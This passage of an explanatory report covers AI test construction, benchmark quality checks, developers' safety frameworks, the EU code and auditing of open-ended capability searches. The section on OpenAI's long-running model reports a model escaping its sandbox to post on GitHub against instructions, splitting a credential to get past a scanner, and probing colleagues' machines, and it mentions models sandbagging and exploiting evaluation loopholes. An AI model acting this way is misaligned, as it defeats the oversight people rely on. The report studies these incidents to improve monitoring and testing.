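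The first check is also lenient, because the supplied material includes text and an item can pass without needing its picture or recording. In the earlier version of the paper, an automated judge rated how much each item relied on the intended ability or type of input. The benchmark combining text, images and sound scored only 49.7 out of 100, even though people accepted about 96–98% of the items in the benchmarks they reviewed. People may accept a question as clear and correct and not notice that it can be answered without its picture or recording.

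On the image benchmarks, eight of the nine models with downloadable parameters averaged below 65%. Models also scored lower on the new benchmarks than on the ones the material came from. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the new benchmarks can still separate models when the old ones have become too easy. However, 14 of the 16 benchmarks went through one or two rounds of the last step, which is meant to lower scores. The mistakes came from two Qwen models, so the new items may be unfairly hard for Qwen models. A team that wants to know whether an ability exists should keep the score from the first version, before the system searched for items the model would fail.

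Simply asking for a harder test worked less reliably. In the earlier version, the researchers requested two art benchmarks, the second harder than the first. Nine of 12 models scored lower on the second, but GPT-5.2's score rose from 64% to 69%.

The earlier version also compares the time needed to make an item. For questions about sound, the software took 0.3 minutes and a person took six, so 200 items would take one hour instead of 20. Saving 19 hours is useful but would barely shorten a 90-day construction delay. Checking can also take longer than writing. At the pace of the experts who checked the *VIALS* questions, checking 200 items would take 53 hours.

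### Which models write good tests?

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, compared models as test writers. They took four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's minds, and summarised the topics and terms of each. They made nine variants in all, some in Chinese and some in which questions could refer to pictures. Six models wrote questions for every variant, and ten models answered them. (One variant had two extra models in each role.)

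The writers produced 16,669 items. Automatic checks removed those that were ambiguous, broke the rules or had a wrong reference answer, leaving 14,893, or 89%. The answering models' responses received 170,580 grades, including some for items that the checks later removed. On the remaining items, a judge model graded about 22% of the responses and fixed rules graded the rest.

Zheng and colleagues use the share of removed items to measure validity. They also measure discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. For item i,

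discrimination = correlation, across models, between getting item i right (1 or 0) and the score on the other items

Suppose four models score 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% on the rest of a test. If only the two best get an item right, its discrimination is 0.95. If only the two worst get it right, its discrimination is −0.95, and the reference answer is probably wrong.

| Model writing the test | Items removed | Average discrimination | Items with negative discrimination |
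|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

GPT-5 mini did best on all three measures, but the ranking depends on the subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall, yet its Chinese computer science questions had the highest discrimination of any model's (0.434), and the checks removed only 5% of them. A developer choosing a model to write tests should try several on the subject being tested.

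Zheng and colleagues report that models that wrote more invalid items also wrote less discriminating ones, with a correlation of −0.62. They suggest that many tests look hard only because their questions are unclear. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on the six models in the table, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

Models' rankings at answering questions correlated only weakly (0.37) with their rankings at writing them. The writing ranking combined discrimination, the share of items removed and the share with negative discrimination. At most eight models both wrote and answered questions, and with so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result is a reason not to assume that the best problem-solver writes the best tests, but the sample is too small to show how closely the two skills are linked.

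Two people also checked a sample of items for fatal flaws. Of the 146 items they both labelled, at least one of them found a flaw in five (3.4%). They agreed on 97.3% of the items, but mainly because they both passed almost everything. They disagreed on about four items, which means they both caught only one of the five flaws. When two people find mostly different flaws, they have probably both missed some. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two people's counts together and divides by the number of flaws they both found. Here it gives between five and nine flaws, depending on how many each person found, though a single shared flaw is very little to base an estimate on.

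Discrimination is a poor guide to items about an unexpected ability. If only the weakest of the four models above could do a task, the item would have a discrimination of −0.73, and a filter for wrong answers might remove it. An item that every current model fails has no measurable discrimination, but *MEGA-Bench* had good reason to keep such tasks when they were valid. A person should review both kinds of item before software deletes them.

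### Pictures and recordings need their own checks

*BenchBench* provides less evidence about multimodal tests than its list of variants suggests. In the variants with pictures, the writing model can add a written instruction describing a visual. The published templates for the answering models contain the question and any options but no image, and the panel includes text-only models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The checks removed 12% of the mathematics questions when the writing models could refer to pictures, compared with 7% when they could not. Some of the remaining questions may have been hard only because they mentioned something the answering models could not see.

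When an item comes with a picture, the picture may not match its label. An image generator asked for three cups may draw four. Software that edits real material can also introduce errors, for example by blurring the detail needed to answer a question. The minimum check is to have a person answer a random sample of questions from the finished picture or recording, without seeing the label or reference answer. If all the answers in a sample of 59 match the reference answers, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the items are wrong. Several BenchHarness benchmarks had a perfect result on 50 items, which at the same confidence level allows an error rate of up to 5.8%.

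The wording may also give the answer away. One BenchHarness item shows an unnamed painting and asks which work originally faced it across a chapel. All three options are paintings El Greco made for a chapel in Toledo. Two of them belonged to the high altar, so someone who knows the chapel can pick the third without seeing the picture. The request had specified that the text must not reveal the painting's identity. The model that Xiong and colleagues show failing this item evidently didn't use the clue, but a model that knew more about the chapel could.

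An input-removed control catches many such leaks but not all. In another item, the model hears a sample of someone's voice, then a conversation about smoking, and has to say which policy that person supports. Three of the four options match the three speakers, and the fourth matches nobody. A model that follows the words but can't tell the voices apart can rule out the fourth and guess correctly a third of the time. Removing the sound would suggest a baseline of 25%, when the right one is 33%. Replacing the recording with a transcript without the speakers' names would reveal the correct baseline.

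Some BenchHarness items have the opposite problem. Their text is written to support a wrong answer, so a model without the picture may score below chance, which makes the picture seem more useful than it is.

The minimum human check for leaks is to have someone who knows the subject try 50 items without the picture or recording and note any clues they used. If each item has four options, someone guessing would get 12 or 13 right on average and would have less than a 2% chance of getting 20 or more.

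Judge models can also lack the evidence they need. The two judges that rated the BenchHarness sound items read transcripts and notes on how the recordings had been made, while the tested models heard the recordings. The judges gave full marks on every scale to a benchmark in which song lyrics overlap with speech. Its specification says that a careful listener must still be able to make out the important words, which nobody can verify from a transcript. In one item, the answer depends on hearing Judy say that she *hasn't* done a dance demonstration. If a loud chorus covered that word, the transcript would be the same. Human reviewers accepted all 200 answers in this benchmark, but their published instructions don't require them to answer from the sound alone.

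A judge that receives the picture or video can still misread it, as He and colleagues found with generated videos. Before testers rely on a judge, a person should look at or listen to at least 50 items and grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The testers should then count wrongly passed and wrongly failed items separately to see whether the judge is too lenient. They can also give the judge the wrong picture or recording for some items. If its verdicts stay the same, it is probably relying on the text.

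The three checks add up to 159 items. At six minutes each, they would take about 16 hours, so a test that software writes in an hour still needs about two working days of a person's time.

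## What can a developer or regulator claim when the list of tests is incomplete?

However well a developer builds its tests, some abilities will have none. Published results therefore need careful wording, because a reader can easily mistake one of these claims for another:

- **"The model cannot do X."** A run of failures is not enough for this. The developer needs a reason why success is out of reach. A text-only model without tools cannot hear a glass being filled, because the sound has no way in. It is also good evidence if X depends on some easier skill that the model still lacks after fine-tuning.
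- **"We did not find X with this much effort."** This takes a valid targeted test and a record of the prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning behind the result.
- **"We did not look for X."** This takes only an honest list of what the developer tested.

A little arithmetic shows how the claims are related. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would detect it if it were there. If the test never gives false alarms, then after a negative result

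probability that the model has X = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose the probability q that a model has some ability is 30%, and d is the probability that a test would detect the ability if the model had it. If a thorough test with d = 80% finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 8%. After a hasty test with d = 20%, it falls only to 26%. With no test, d = 0 and the probability stays at 30%. A developer or regulator can say that the model "cannot" do something only if d is practically 1.

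Developers seldom publish an estimate of d. They could get a rough one by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it can do X fairly well, then giving it to testers who don't know which copy they have.

A report that doesn't mention an ability is harder to interpret than any of these statements. For example, readers of the system card for o3 and o4-mini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested geolocation again. A developer can't name an ability that nobody has imagined, so it can say at most which abilities it tested, how long people explored the model freely, and that it doesn't know what else the model can do.

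Developers can also admit that they cannot make the first claim. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Once it reached that conclusion, OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra without waiting for proof. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra did meet the threshold. Acting before there is proof is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it depends on having a named danger and a threshold for it.

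### What the companies' frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such thresholds in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
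3. The harm is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm was not already achievable in the same way without frontier AI.
5. The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

Most of the abilities in the earlier sections would fail the third criterion. A model that helps a stalker find someone's street from a photo could ruin that person's life and still fall far short of it. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies, but with less scrutiny.

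The second criterion means that OpenAI can't track a danger until somebody knows how to test for it. It puts some of these dangers in Research Categories, for which it commits to developing threat models and tests. They include nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions. If an ability is in neither the tracked nor the research categories, OpenAI can't add it until it reviews those categories, which it does periodically or when it learns something significant.

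OpenAI interprets negative results cautiously. It tries to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model, but still treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's abilities. It is less specific about how much evidence is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, and argues that this makes the framework a weak commitment.

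Anthropic and Google DeepMind also start from severe harms. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and sabotage by the model, and it now relies on periodic risk reports, where Anthropic can discuss a danger that has no threshold yet. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind can add a domain when it revises the framework, as it did with manipulation.

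OpenAI had made the opposite decision about manipulation a few months earlier, when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said that the risk did not fit the new criteria and that much of it needed a response from society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, argued that society could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level defined in the previous version, and that companies need to track risks long before they become problems. Two leading developers with similar models therefore disagreed about whether this ability belonged on the list.

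### What the EU code requires

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories have to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models.

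Measure 3.2 of the code requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, to improve their understanding of the systemic risk and to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The same measure asks for evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk. If showing the model a photograph of a failed experiment could help someone make a pathogen, testing it with text alone would not be enough.

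This duty is stronger than checking a fixed list, but it is still tied to systemic risk, so a signatory doesn't have to find out whether its model can hear how full a glass is. The measure also doesn't specify a number of hours or prompts, so two companies could make very different efforts and both claim to have met it.

Legal duties can still affect which abilities a company covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework's contents page lists harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

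### OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warned that reliable testing before release had become harder because models can tell tests from real use and increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. Five months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a case in which the company's tests had missed something because the model kept working for much longer than the tests had allowed for.

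OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was letting a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet), then posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in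 record-setting entries.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable alone, so a control that approves one action at a time can miss the overall aim.

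OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It wrote new adversarial evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because forgetting them had contributed to the problem.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

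OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of those, the model had no good reason to explore other machines and try to get into some belonging to other employees, but it did both. OpenAI restored limited access under monitoring and wrote several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

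This is good evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal things that a fixed set of tests misses, and that a developer can quickly turn them into new tests. It is weaker evidence that the repaired system was safe. OpenAI gave no figures for the replay, which used the kind of incident that the safeguards were designed for, so it provides little evidence about how they would handle an unexpected one. The case also concerned a software agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show how many unexpected abilities a model has with pictures or sound, or whether staff would notice them.

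The procedure also works only where someone is monitoring the model. In the same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It expanded the monitoring afterwards.

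### Why one round of testing goes out of date

A model can become more capable after its tests even if nobody changes its parameters. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements non-model gains and describe three main kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power each time the model works on a problem.
- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, better prompts, narrow fine-tuning or teams of agents.
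- **Asset gain** comes from things the original testers didn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Inference gain is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 0.2% of independent attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed, while a user who tries 1,000 times has an 86% chance and can identify a working attack by running each attempt. If the cost per attempt falls a hundredfold after release, the user's 1,000 attempts cost no more than the tester's ten.

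Goemans and colleagues give examples of all three kinds. A method that combines many attempts enabled a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. For asset gain, they cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They expect further gains from robot bodies, models that keep learning after release and interactions among many agents.

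They conclude that decisions based mainly on testing before release will become less reliable. Developers can't predict everything that people will build around a model, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published. They suggest asking what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do. A claim this narrow is easier to test, and it is easier to tell when it is out of date. For example, a claim about an attacker with $1,000 and a week needs revising when $1,000 buys ten times as many attempts.

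The main objection is that the model itself still limits what is possible. Many impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so testing the model remains the best place to start. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that the number of people who can reach a dangerous level still grows as cheaper models catch up. Both points seem right, but the paper gives no general measure of how large the gains are and calls for research to produce one.

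### Staged access

If one round of testing isn't enough, a developer can release a model gradually and keep testing throughout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment can also happen in stages. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of vetted customers on November 5 and planned to add the other approved customers over the following weeks.

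How much a stage can reveal depends on the number of sessions N, the share p in which the surprise occurs, and the chance r that somebody recognises it:

chance of catching it at least once ≈ 1 − exp(−N · p · r)

Suppose 500 employees each start ten sessions a day for ten working days, for a total of 50,000 sessions. If an unexpected ability appears once in 10,000 sessions and people recognise it one time in five, the chance of catching it is 63%. Another two weeks would raise this to 86%. If it appears once in a million sessions, the chance after two weeks is only 1%.

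The formula also assumes that early users behave like later ones, which is unlikely when the early users are vetted security specialists.

This stage can take a lot of compute and time. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. It had also paused part of its training for two weeks, and many workloads involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments. Most of that compute and delay came from protecting against dangerous models, so a company looking for surprising uses of a photo tool could manage with much less. But any delay keeps a useful model from people who would benefit and gives an advantage to competitors who skip the stage.

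### Retesting and incident reports

Retesting takes less work. If a developer reran 60 tests on five models every quarter, and each rerun took three hours of staff time, that would take 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. But rerunning an old test with the old settings on an unchanged model will mostly reproduce the old score, so the developer has to use the best current tools and prompts each time, which takes more skilled work.

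Developers can also combine scheduled retesting with triggers. OpenAI reassesses a model when a significant change, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing its parameters, means the existing report no longer reasonably applies. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to get more out of a model. Triggers save effort but miss improvements that people keep to themselves, so an occasional scheduled round is still worthwhile. Neither helps much once a developer has published a model's parameters, because it can't take back the copies even if it learns that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

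Incident reports add evidence from outside the company's own tests. The EU code requires signatories to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. That threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but an unexpected ability may go unreported until it has done serious harm. The GitHub submission would probably not have qualified, although OpenAI built better tests from minor failures of that kind. A lower threshold for confidential reports would catch more of these failures, but it would also bring in many trivial reports and create some risk of leaking methods that others could copy.

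Reporting rules can also discourage testing. If a company must disclose every dangerous ability it finds but not what it looked for, it can reduce what it has to disclose by testing less. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring companies to report which tests they ran and which areas they chose not to test, along with the results.

### Can anyone audit an open-ended duty?

An inspector can check whether a company ran a named test, but it is much harder to check whether the company searched well enough for abilities nobody has named. One company could search for an afternoon and call it open-ended testing, while another could search for a thousand hours and still be blamed for missing something an amateur found in a week. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar worry that rules for how companies organise their safety work can turn into box-ticking and favour large companies that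 can afford the paperwork.

OpenAI has accepted the need for stronger documentation, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company treats them as a goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to argue about rigorously. *How we measure alignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, separates known risks, which get fixed tests, from the rest, and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

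A regulator could make an open-ended duty more precise by asking for records of the search, including who explored the model, for how long, with which types of input and tools, and what became of each lead. An auditor could then see, for example, that nobody had explored audio. Outside assessors with access to the company's systems could check that the records were genuine. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced such an arrangement with four research organisations in November 2026, though their task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to search for new abilities.

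Records of effort are easy to pad, so the auditor should sometimes test the search itself. It could have an independent team fine-tune ten harmless abilities into copies of the model, such as recognising a type of engine from its sound, and see how many the company's explorers find. Planted abilities may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and preparing them would take time. But if the explorers find two of the ten, the regulator has a rough estimate of d for their search, which a count of hours can't provide.
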